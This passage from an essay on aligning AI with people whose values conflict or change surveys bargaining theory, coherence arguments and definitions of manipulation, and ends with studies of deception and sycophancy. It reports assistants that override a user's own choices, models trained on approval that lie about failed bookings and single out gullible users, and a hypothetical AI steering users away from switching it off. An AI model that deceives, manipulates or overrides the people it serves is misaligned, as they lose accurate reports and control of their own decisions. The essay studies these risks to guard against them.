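An assistant of this kind may also change Σ. If it learns from her approval, it will gradually learn how her parts combine to produce that approval, and it can then get more approval by changing those parts.

In their second example, a user asks for a nice holiday destination for herself and her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner arguments. It concludes that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone, that staying at Pete's place would cure the fear, and that she would secretly prefer someone less selfish. It infers that she wants to break up, so it books somewhere horrible to start the quarrel. The assistant follows the wishes of different parts of her, but it replaces her way of weighing those wishes with its own, which has far more computing power behind it.

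Some of the planner's reasoning resembles the case of Fred's diamond. She may never have thought of Pete's place, and a helper could simply mention it. But no missing fact shows that her dislike of selfishness should outweigh her attachment to her partner, and the planner decides that for her. Even if the planner is right that she would leave him after years of thought, she has not done that thinking, and she would not accept a ruined holiday as a valid reason for leaving.

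One reader of the post proposed that we stop inferring values and build assistants that do what people say and avoid damage. This would stop the planner, and perhaps the productivity assistant too, if making someone indifferent to her friends counts as damage. Another reader answered that people already disagree about what counts as damage, such as surgery that lengthens healthy leg bones, and will disagree more as the options get stranger.

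Developers could also train a large model to represent the whole person, conflicts included, and then give every part more computing power. Kulveit and Hadshar expect the result to depend more on the process than on the person, because some values are easier to represent or compute than others, and different values may grow at different rates.

Kulveit and Hadshar argue that if nobody specifies how a system should treat divided people, almost any behaviour will count as aligned on some reading. Their example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that told a New York Times reporter it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Most people took this as plain misalignment, and Kulveit and Hadshar do not claim that Sydney was aligned. But the reporter presumably wanted a shocking story, and he got one without leaving his wife. Part of Microsoft may have wanted the attention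 while another part worried about bad publicity.

### Preferences about preferences

Kulveit and Hadshar argue that asking a user which of her conflicting wishes she would like to keep only moves the conflict up a level, to her preferences about her preferences. A smoker has such a preference when he wishes he did not want cigarettes.

Suppose the user wants both to work late and to see her friends. If she put work first, she would come to admire dedication and wish she cared less about company. If she put her friends first, she would come to admire warmth and wish she cared less about work. Either way, her wishes and her opinion of those wishes would support each other, so she would have no reason to change. The assistant has to choose between these two stable combinations of wishes and opinions, not just between two wishes. It could ask whether she would rather admire dedication or warmth,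 but each version of her would prefer her own answer. Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that people have many such stable combinations, possibly infinitely many.

The remedy still works when no part of a person wants to keep one of the conflicting desires. If the smoker wants his craving gone and no part of him wants to keep it, an assistant that helps him quit isn't taking sides. The user's case is harder because, at every level, she has desires that support each of her two wishes.

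### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

Bargaining among the person's parts would settle the conflict more exactly. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved what form any Pareto-optimal bargain must take. He had separate parties in mind, such as two countries sharing a powerful AI or a couple sharing a robot. The parties want different things and hold different beliefs, and although each knows what the other believes, neither wishes to change its mind any further.

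If the parties share the same beliefs, the machine should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, and the weights stay fixed. This is a well-known result of the economist John Harsanyi. If their beliefs differ, the weights have to move. After the machine has made some observations *o*, party *i*'s weight is proportional to

*w*ᵢ × Pᵢ(*o*),

where *w*ᵢ is the party's starting weight and Pᵢ(*o*) is the probability that its beliefs gave to those observations. The machine also uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party.

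*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains why both parties would agree to this. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each scores 30 for a whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet on the colour. If they start with equal weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 90%, and the robot gives her the whole cake. Critch and Russell prove that under any fixed weights, at least one of them would expect less than 27.

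The bet looks less attractive to an outsider. One of them will score 30 and the other nothing, for a total of 30 points, compared with 40 if they share. At most one of them can average more than 20 from the bet, whatever the true chance of a red cake, so both expect to gain only because at least one of them is badly wrong about that chance.

Now apply the rule to two parts of one person. They start with equal weight, and one gives each observation a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.6. After ten observations, the ratio of their weights is

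(0.8 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 17.8,

so the first part holds 17.8/18.8 of the weight, or about 95%. It would have had 81% after five observations, and would have 99.7% after twenty.

The two parts' values do not enter the calculation, and the observations need not concern anything either part values, just as the colour of the cake did not matter to Alice or Bob. If one part of a woman cares about her career and another about her friends, the part that cares about her friends could lose nearly all its influence because the career part was better at predicting rain.

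Kulveit and Hadshar call the result "somewhat cruel" and suspect that it has a systematic bias. If each part has limited thinking time, it must split that time between predicting the world and working out what it values. A part that wants money has little to work out, while a part that wants to be a good friend has a lot. The part with the simpler value would have more time left for prediction, and so would gain weight relative to the other. They expect a similar bias in a market where the parts trade computing time, since complex values would take more of it to serve.

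Critch describes a bargain that informed parties would accept in advance, and he doesn't claim it is a complete solution. He points out that a machine serving only one party is also Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't determine which starting weights are fair. A part that loses weight can also regain it. If the second part gave each of the next ten observations a probability of 0.8 and the first gave each 0.6, their weights would be equal again, although the agent might by then have done things it could not undo.

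The parts' weights change only if the parts keep different beliefs. In Kulveit and Hadshar's own model, all the parts share one world model, so their weights would not change. An assistant could also keep the weights fixed by having the parts pool what they know before they bargain. The rule was designed for strangers who stick to their own beliefs, and it is dangerous to apply it to the parts of one person, none of which has agreed to any bet.

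Critch also speculates that if a person roughly followed such a policy, growing to favour one set of values might feel to her like finding the answer to a moral question. If so, she could not tell from that feeling whether she had learned something about friendship or had only become used to trusting a good forecaster.

### Is inconsistency a reason to change?

All of these methods treat inner conflict as something to remove, and the usual argument for removing it is the money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021, written mainly by Katja Grace) accepts that incoherent preferences expose their holder to losses, but denies that the preferences must therefore become coherent. For that to happen, the holder has to notice the conflict, stand to lose enough to care, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to change her preferences.

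Grace doubts that people automatically meet one of these conditions, treating the loss as a reason to change, though it looks as if they would. The diner with circular tastes lost a cent through a series of swaps, each of which he approved. He could conclude that his tastes need reform, or that losing the cent was fine. Similarly, someone might be willing to exchange a red ball for either ten or fifteen blue ones, in either direction. She can give fifteen blue balls for a red one, then exchange it for ten, and end up five short through two trades she considered fair. She could also give ten blue balls for a red one, then exchange it for fifteen, and end up five ahead. By her own exchange rates, then, having five fewer blue balls is no worse than having five more.

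This goes too far as a description of people. Nearly everyone who noticed the pattern would mind losing the balls, and would probably settle on a price of about twelve. Grace similarly thinks that a creature reforming itself would usually end up much as it was, with less conflict. She accepts that some pressure towards coherence exists, but nobody knows how strong it is, and it may often be too weak to matter.

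An assistant could put much more pressure on a person to resolve conflicts among her preferences. On her own, she can't list all her preferences or rewrite them at will, and she seldom loses much by leaving the conflicts unresolved. A capable assistant could search for these conflicts and, in an afternoon, resolve ones she would otherwise have lived with for decades. Its designers might reward it for doing so.

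It matters whether a divided person would be better off without her conflicts. Carlsmith acknowledges that consistency is, in one sense, more than a matter of taste, because some combinations of decisions are impossible. A person can't both buy a suit and not buy it, even if she says she doesn't care about consistency. He also notes that slaveholders could have said they would just follow their intuitions, although he thinks that people who deny moral facts still need to explain what would make those intuitions wrong.

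Someone with circular preferences can act on each one on a different day, but the preferences cause trouble when she has to choose between lotteries. In Carlsmith's example, a person prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery ticket gives her an apple or a pear with equal chances, and another gives her an orange or a grape with equal chances. If she compares the apple with the orange and the pear with the grape, the first ticket is better in both comparisons. If she compares the grape with the apple and the orange with the pear, the second is better in both. Every prize has the same chance, so neither way of matching them seems more correct. She therefore seems to have a decisive reason to prefer each ticket to the other.

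A person who keeps reversing her own plans also wastes effort, and may get less of everything she wants, including the things her parts agree on. AI Impacts compares an incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different aims, so it expands into textiles one week and cuts back to its main business the next.

Carlsmith used to like the money-pump argument a lot and now likes it less. His main complaint is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can become coherent only by overruling a preference she really has, and she may care more about each of those preferences than about a dollar. She can often avoid the pump by choosing one option in advance and sticking to it. Even where she can't, she might gain more from improving something else, such as her public speaking, than from repairing her preferences.

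He also warns against describing the parts of a person as small agents with complete goals. A preference for A over B may only be a disposition to pick A when those are the options. This limits how well any bargaining theory can describe people, because Critch's theorem assumes that each party has a full set of beliefs and a score for every outcome. An assistant that treated a person's parts this way would have to invent most of those beliefs and scores.

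Carlsmith's discussion supports a narrower conclusion than the money pump argument does. A person's inner conflict deserves attention when it blocks a decision or keeps doing damage, and she has the best claim to say how much is worth giving up to end it. The discussion does not give an assistant general permission to resolve her conflicts for her.

### Leaving some choices unranked

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that assistants should leave many of these conflicts in place. It gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without thinking them equally good. If she thought them equal, an extra 100 euros for moving would decide the matter, and it probably wouldn't. Her preferences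 are therefore incomplete, and no utility function can represent them, because it would give each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Incomplete preferences also seem to leave her open to a money pump. Suppose she can stay at home with 1,000 euros. She exchanges this for the move abroad, and then exchanges the move for staying at home without the money, because she doesn't rank the move above or below either option. She ends up at home, 1,000 euros poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Thornley and by Petersen that avoids this with a rule against accepting any option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up home with the money, she may not accept home without it. The rule prevents the loss, but it means that her past choices decide something her preferences leave open.

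In narrow settings, people are usually willing to rank all their options. They trade quality against price when buying groceries, and time against comfort when planning a journey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want coherence only within a role or context. The productivity assistant would rank ways of arranging a working day but would not extend that ranking to the rest of the user's life.

If an assistant maximises its total score across all contexts, and scores higher for planning a working day than for planning an evening with friends, it has a reason to steer the user towards work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that it should compare two futures only if they contain the same sequence of contexts. It would then not rank a month with twenty requests about work against a month with ten, so it would have no reason to steer the user towards either one.

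They admit that nobody knows how to engineer this at scale. Like an indifferent agent, an assistant that doesn't rank the two months has no reason to avoid accidentally pushing her towards one of them, so the rules of its role have to protect her from that.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest holding a general-purpose assistant to the standard of a good human assistant. Such an assistant would recognise that some choices are hard, help the person make an informed decision, and remain agnostic about which option is best. It would let her values change without manipulating them. It would book the couple a pleasant hotel, and would talk about the relationship if she raised it. They acknowledge that legitimate changes in values are difficult to separate from illegitimate ones, so the standard still depends on a distinction that nobody has worked out how to draw.

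### No hidden goal for everyone

The same disagreement arises over whole societies. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, criticise the view that a society has some deep, perhaps hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and that all disagreement is ultimately misunderstanding. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 paper as an example of this view.

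Leibo and colleagues think that societies work even though their members want different things and no argument will change that. In their view, a society stays stable because it has ways to resolve conflict, including a shared sense of what is appropriate in each setting. People behave differently with friends, with family and at the office, and a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from one that serves customers. They think that aiming to align AI with a single objective may do harm, because one group may end up imposing its values on the others.

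This is only partly fair as a criticism of CEV, because CEV does not need everyone to share one objective. But Yudkowsky did expect many quarrels to disappear once people knew more, and Leibo and colleagues reject that expectation.

Their view also suggests a different way to treat a divided person. She may have no hidden preference between her work and her friends, and may manage well with a rule that she stops working at six. The rule settles most evenings without deciding which matters more to her, and an assistant could help her keep it. But a compromise like this can be unfair, and a familiar one can last long after it has stopped serving her. Leibo and colleagues say that shared norms can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good, which was the problem the ancient Greeks had with their machine.

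### When someone has to decide

Leaving a conflict unresolved works as long as nothing depends on resolving it. Suppose a visa offer expires on Friday and the woman still can't choose between security and political freedom. If her assistant stays agnostic, she will remain where she is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to AI systems that reliably promote one outcome when a person has not formed a preference, but a default that always favours staying put does this too.

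An assistant can ask a divided person again later if she is conscious. If she were unconscious and a hospital needed an answer about a risky operation, her assistant might find that her values supported both consenting and refusing. It could follow her last stated wish, ask her sister or draw lots. Each method would produce a decision, but none would show that she preferred it. Because her values would support either answer, the assistant could also choose the one that served its own interests. People often know whom they trust before they know what they want, so she could reduce that danger by choosing the tie-breaker while she was well.

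For groups, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the norms that each AI system follows. Where they can't agree, each side can often run its own system, which has few drawbacks if the systems hardly affect anyone else. This won't help people in a valley who must decide whether to build a dam. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest using norms that people *would* agree to, which would save a great deal of actual negotiation. But somebody then has to work out what people would accept under conditions they have not experienced. That is extrapolation again, so whoever does it can still steer the result, and there can still be several equally good answers.

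Elections and courts can decide about the dam without finding a shared goal, as Leibo and colleagues would expect. The losing side doesn't have to believe that it really wanted the outcome, and it can campaign for a different one next time. CEV was meant to justify a decision even to the people who opposed it, on the grounds that they would have agreed if they had known more. A vote doesn't provide that justification, but its absence is easier to accept when the losers will get another vote than when an AI has already flooded the valley.

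## A ten-minute conversation that changes someone's values

A good assistant lets people's values change without manipulating them, and in ordinary life most people can tell the difference. *New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong, 2017) describes how they could lose that ability. Hardly anyone sees harm in a pleasant ten-minute conversation between two people who disagree, but most people see harm in brainwashing someone until he will take any order and betray everything he used to believe in. At present, nobody can brainwash someone like this through a pleasant ten-minute conversation. A capable enough AI might be able to, and the same conversation would then be both pleasant and brainwashing. Armstrong notes that people have fallen in love in under ten minutes, and that nobody knows how hard such a change is to produce.

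Rules against improper influence usually forbid coercion and deception. The AI in this puzzle could obey both rules, since it doesn't need to threaten anyone or say anything false. These rules work fairly well among humans, partly because human persuaders are weak. In ten minutes, a stranger who isn't allowed to lie or threaten will rarely change what someone lives for, so nobody has needed a rule about the conversation itself.

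Asking people doesn't settle the matter either. They say such conversations are fine and act accordingly, but Armstrong points out that it is hard to tell how much of their approval depends on what they expect to happen afterward. An extrapolating agent that talks to people about their values would constantly face this problem. Arbital's filter for valid arguments would have to tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

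### Why the line is hard to draw

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody has found a principled line between advice and manipulation. (Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.) He wants a definition of this line that is precise enough to build into an AI's motives, and robust enough that a very capable AI could not satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose.

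Byrnes needs it for a particular design, an AI with motives loosely modelled on human ones. The AI would want people to feel good and to respect their preferences and norms itself. He worries that the first motive would eventually override the second. The AI could follow every social norm while the norms gradually shifted towards a future of engineered bliss. A norm against manipulation would prevent this only if it stayed fixed while the others changed.

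Byrnes attributes the difficulty to people thinking about manipulation in terms of free will. If someone lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it, we attribute the press to the liar's will instead of Ahmed's. This treats a person's will as having no earlier cause. Byrnes considers that false, because hunger, biology and circumstances all shape what people want. An AI that could predict people well would see even their deepest wishes as responses to conditions it can change, and it would have trouble saying which actions were really theirs. People also call the same influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

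A commenter replied that one can describe deception without mentioning free will. One person spreads falsehoods that predictably give another person false beliefs, and the deceived person then acts on those beliefs in ways that serve the deceiver. This seems right about deception, but it doesn't help with Armstrong's conversation, where nobody has to believe anything false.

Byrnes also considers substitutes that alignment researchers have proposed. Max Harms, for example, would penalise an AI for any difference between a person's values and those she would have had if the AI had done nothing. Harms calls this a stopgap, since it would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what someone wants. Harms answered that he meant only what people want for its own sake. In his view, the AI may tell someone that a shop is closed,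 but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, though he still has no idea how to give his kind of AI such an abstract motive.

Another way to tell counsel from manipulation is to compare the person's new views with what she would conclude on her own after unlimited reflection in good conditions. An AI would be counselling her if it moved her towards those conclusions and manipulating her if it moved her away from them. Byrnes thinks this test is worth considering, but it assumes that her reflection would have a single result, and Carlsmith gave good reasons to doubt that.

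In the comments on Byrnes's essay, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave the best argument that a usable definition exists. He reasoned that a general intelligence probably solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones. If the part working on one small problem could rewrite the goals of the other parts, the whole system would fail, so any powerful intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth admits that this doesn't show what the solution is. The argument may also not apply to people, because nothing determines what a person should want in the way that the larger problem determines what each part of a mind should work on.

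### Ruth leaves her church

Even without a complete definition, a simple test might catch the worst cases. Suppose Ruth has belonged to a strict church all her life. She asks an AI to help with her household budget and mentions that she gives the church a tenth of her income. Ten minutes later, she has decided to leave it. (The case would be just as hard if the AI had talked an atheist into joining.)

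**True statements only.** The AI may have told Ruth nothing but the truth and still have misled her by its selection. Suppose she starts out 98% confident that her church is what it claims to be, which is odds of 49 to 1. The AI knows hundreds of facts about the church, half of them favourable. It tells her ten unfavourable ones, each of which would reasonably cut her odds by a factor of 1.5 if she had come across it by chance. Together they cut her odds by

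1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58,

which leaves her about 46% confident. Ten facts picked at random would on average have left her odds where they were. She now knows ten more true things and has a less accurate picture of her church. The rule also forbids too much, because Ruth might ask the AI to play a sceptic so that she can practise defending her faith, and it would then have to say things it considers false.

Requiring the whole truth would prevent facts from being left out, but nobody can hear the whole truth about a church in ten minutes. Giovanni also reached a different conclusion when only the order of the facts changed.

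One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that people can consent beforehand to being changed, and that the result is then therapy or coaching. But if Ruth agreed to a chat about religion, she would be agreeing to what she imagines the chat to be, which is Armstrong's difficulty again. Another commenter pointed out that quite a few people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel they were manipulated.

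The AI could first tell her what it expects, for example that nine in ten people with her background leave their church after this conversation. Her consent would then mean much more. She would probably refuse, which isn't always a good result. If her church has taught her never to listen to outsiders, and its leaders are stealing from her, a rule that requires her approval protects those leaders.

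Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, suggested a subtler version in the same comments. He starts from a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which asks people to trust their own later opinions. In symbols,

P_now(A | P_later(A) = *x*) = *x*,

so if Ruth learned that she would later give a claim a probability of *x*, she should give it that probability now. There are obvious exceptions, such as opinions she will hold when drunk. Demski calls a process of changing one's mind legitimate if the person would defer to its results in this way. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate.

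This explains why Ruth might trust a year of reading both sides but not ten minutes with a brilliant persuader. The explanation, however, depends on her trust being well placed. Someone raised in a closed group may trust its leader and distrust libraries. Demski says legitimacy is only a convenient term, and he expects a full account of it to be as complicated as human values.

**Approval afterwards** is the weakest of the five tests, because the more thoroughly an AI changes someone, the more certain the AI is to pass. The person brainwashed into valuing paperclips approves of the change. An honest adviser can also fail the test. If Ruth's accountant shows her that the pastor is stealing, she might leave the church, lose her friends and wish she had never found out, even though the accountant did nothing wrong.

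ARC Theory, a group of alignment researchers, has an idea for repairing the test by consulting more of Ruth's possible future selves. According to a commenter who was not sure they had understood it, the AI would take an action only if her long-term future selves approved of it on the whole, including those who would exist if it had acted differently. The selves it never spoke to would then have a say, and an honest AI would tell them how the others had turned out. This works well against an advertisement that makes people crave paperclips, because every self who hasn't seen it would be horrified.

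Ruth's case is less clear-cut because the secular Ruth approves of the conversation and the believing Ruth does not. The result depends on how much weight the designers give to each branch. The commenter describes a similar case, in which one experience would make a person care more about cats and no experience would make her care more about dogs. Equal weights would probably give her half of the change, but Ruth can't partly leave her church. The commenter also expects the scheme to break down for very superintelligent minds.

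**Responsiveness to reasons.** Philosophers often describe manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. By this standard, hypnotising Ruth is manipulation and arguing with her is not. But an AI that knows she gives stories about children far more weight than statistics can put every point against the church as a story about a child, and so work through her reasoning without bypassing it. The standard would also rule out many changes that seem healthy, since people gain and lose faith through music, grief, friendship or a week in the mountains, often without considering an argument.

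A more promising version checks whether the result depends on the listener. A commenter on Byrnes's essay imagined an AI that wants a future full of pink ponies and adapts its words to each person so that everyone ends up wanting ponies. One could predict the result without knowing whom the AI was talking to, whereas a counsellor's conversations end differently with different people. An AI's record over many conversations can therefore be checked for uniform results. If 990 of 1,000 believers leave their churches after asking it about their budgets, something is wrong, even if every transcript looks innocent. But uniform results can be innocent, since everyone who learns that a bridge has collapsed takes another road.

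Designers might therefore want an AI that does not care what people end up wanting. Byrnes sees much merit in this, but he needs AI to explain strange and important truths, and he doubts it could do this without caring whether the listener understood. A commenter proposed that the AI should aim for people to understand the evidence fully and let them draw their own conclusions. This is probably the best rule for Ruth. The AI would still need a test of understanding that a believer can pass, because if it took her continued faith as proof of confusion, it would keep explaining until she left.

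**The ability to go back.** A change seems less alarming if Ruth can undo it, but she won't go back to her church if she no longer wants to, even if it would welcome her at any time and the AI offers to argue the other side whenever she likes. She would be better protected if she had agreed beforehand to wait three months before leaving, talk to her sister and her pastor, and stay away from the AI in the meantime. The wait would help if she was in a passing mood, but not if what she cares about had changed for good. Requiring that changes be reversible would also rule out ordinary learning, because someone who finds out that her church forged its founding documents can't go back to not knowing it.

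Together, these five tests would catch more than any one alone. Ruth's AI would look very bad if it had picked one-sided facts, hidden its forecast and produced the same result in nearly everyone it spoke to. But an AI that had to pass all five tests could hardly teach anyone anything important.

### Leaving the judgement to people

Instead of using a definition, a designer could have the AI learn which interactions people judge to be good or bad. Byrnes expects this to seem like the obvious answer to anyone who works on language models. He offers no opinion on those models, but for the AI he has in mind, this approach brings back his original worry. If the AI learns its standards from human judgement while gradually changing that judgement, those standards could end up somewhere nobody would have accepted at the start, as Gandhi's values did when he took the pills.

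One commenter thought that people could manage this well enough by telling the AI not to do anything they consider manipulative and to report borderline cases. An AI that liked pink ponies would then have to tell its user that it planned to keep presenting them favorably, and the user could tell it to stop. Another commenter replied that such an AI would look for methods that the user doesn't count as manipulation, and might steer him away from asking the question that would lead him to switch it off. The first commenter answered that this objection assumes the AI cares more about ponies than about following instructions.

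They disagree about what the AI wants, and better wording of the rule won't settle that. An AI that wants to respect the rule can use its intelligence to find cases the user overlooked, while one that wants something else will use it to find gaps in the rule.

Some partial measures do not require a complete answer. Another commenter would let an AI argue openly for a conclusion, in a note that people can read and judge, but would not let it slant its other work to produce that conclusion. Byrnes also considers an AI that is a brilliant engineer but too socially clueless to manipulate people even if it tried. He has ideas about how to build one, but doubts that a very capable AI would stay clueless. He guesses that manipulation and related concepts have no precise definition that would be useful for alignment, and that he will have to look for other approaches.

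### Scoring a life by changing standards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) approaches the same problem mathematically. In the usual model of an AI's decisions, one fixed reward function scores everything the AI does. In the paper's model, a person can be in different cognitive states, written θ, which include her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can move her from one state to another. The earlier worry was that an agent that steers a learning process may have a motive to corrupt the answer. Carroll and colleagues instead assume that the AI already knows all of a person's reward functions, and ask which it should serve.

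In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially assigns −100 points to each time the AI shows him the theories and 10 to each time it does nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns 100 points to each showing and −100 to each time the AI does nothing. If the AI stops showing him the theories, he returns to his original values. The totals over ten days are as follows:

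| What the AI does | Scored by the original Bob | Scored by the conspiracy theorist | Scored each day by the Bob of that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Shows conspiracy theories daily | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

No course of action is best by both Bobs' standards. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity. Treating Bob's state of mind as one more fact about the world, with a single reward function that takes it into account, doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the designer still has to decide how that function should score a day on which Bob changes. If it scores each day by the standards Bob holds that day, the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

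They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose standards count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Converts Bob if the AI plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Converts Bob even if the AI plans only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Locks in her first values, and would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
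| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve further, and can still push her somewhere she will hate |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how she develops | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
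| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it can turn her into a different one |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that the AI could bring about | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |

Serving a person's initial standards can lead an AI to change her, even though the AI gains nothing by altering the standards themselves. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI can motivate him to become one, but he will hate the life. An AI that serves Derek's initial standards will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

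They list CEV as an example of privileged reward, because it gives authority to one idealised set of wishes. An AI that served those wishes could leave the actual person as unhappy as Derek.

ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the total score that the person would expect in state θ. Among the permitted policies, the AI must pick one that is Pareto optimal across the versions of her. Each showing of conspiracy theories costs the original Bob 110 points compared with doing nothing, so he vetoes them all. The rule would let an AI find Ruth a cheaper electricity supplier, since both Ruths would be glad of the money, but not touch her gifts to the church.

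This rule is a sensible way to treat Ruth, but it works less well as the AI becomes more capable, because it gives a veto to every version of her that the AI could produce. If the AI could turn her into almost anyone, it would have to satisfy nearly every possible version of her, including one who hates cheap electricity. Limiting the veto to reasonable versions would solve this, but the designers would then have to say which changes are reasonable.

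Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably help either. An AI that maximises real-time reward leaves Bob alone if it plans only two steps ahead, since he would score two days of conspiracy theories at −100 + 100 = 0 and two quiet days at 20. With three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and the AI converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot change back. If her long-run average score after the change exceeds the best she could get without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward will change her once it plans far enough ahead. But short planning is also dangerous, because an AI that ignores the future has no reason to avoid clickbait, which pleases a user now and erodes her trust later.

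They argue that existing systems already resemble some of the riskier objectives. Recommender systems learn from what users click at each moment, which is close to real-time reward. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to final reward and can reward a model for winning over the rater. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions and describe what training rewards. How much chat models actually change people's judgements is an empirical question.

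In the appendix, Carroll and colleagues keep Bob's numbers but change the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and would want the AI to nudge her the next time too. Many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the AI that converted Bob, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so any objective that depends only on the mathematics must treat them alike. The same numbers could also describe Ruth's case.

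This formal version of Armstrong's puzzle is strong evidence against relying on satisfaction scores alone, but weaker evidence that no rule could work. The model has a single action called "influence", so it leaves out whether the AI told the truth, what it disclosed and whether it gave reasons. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, but they doubt that anyone could capture everything relevant in practice. The tests applied to Ruth support that doubt, since each required a further judgement about which influences are acceptable.

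Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count. That is true, but human helpers could not have changed Ruth's deepest commitments in ten minutes even if they had tried. Their record gives us some reason for confidence in an AI about as persuasive as a good friend, but much less reason for confidence in one far more persuasive than any human.

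## Measured effects of chat models on people's judgements

Carroll and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that training on people's ratings can reward an AI for winning over the rater. Researchers have since produced this effect in language models and have begun to measure how much conversations with such models change real people's judgements.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made the model more likely to repeat behaviour rated thumbs-up and less likely to repeat behaviour rated thumbs-down. The conversations had about 128,000 different starting points in four settings: therapy-like talk,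 booking a ticket, advice about whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

The model had been through safety training, and at first it behaved well in almost every situation, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking failed, it claimed the booking had gone through, or asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It left out the drawbacks of smoking when users were wondering whether to start.

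Every simulated user in those runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Only users whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An extrapolating agent would know far more about each person than a line of description conveys, so it could more easily tell who can be won over.

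The countermeasures had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, though, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

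Public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, often showed no change. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An auditor who trusted this reasoning would have been reassured, though Williams and colleagues caution that it may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

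All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose which ones would reward harm. The results show what training on approval can produce when users approve of things that are bad for them, but are little evidence of how often users do so. The training also took into account only the next one or two exchanges. Attempts to extend this to as many as ten were too unstable to produce more harm, so the experiments don't show whether a model would learn to change someone's values gradually.

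In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might together have caused the problem. Willison (2025) highlighted OpenAI's admission that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

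Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Flattering everyone is also much less sinister than singling out vulnerable people. Still, this failure involved real users, and pre-release checks did not prevent it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most attempts to train models not to manipulate people have had mixed success. Training a model to say true things can accidentally reward subtler deception, and labelling text as AI-generated has not reduced manipulation.

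### Moral verdicts on request

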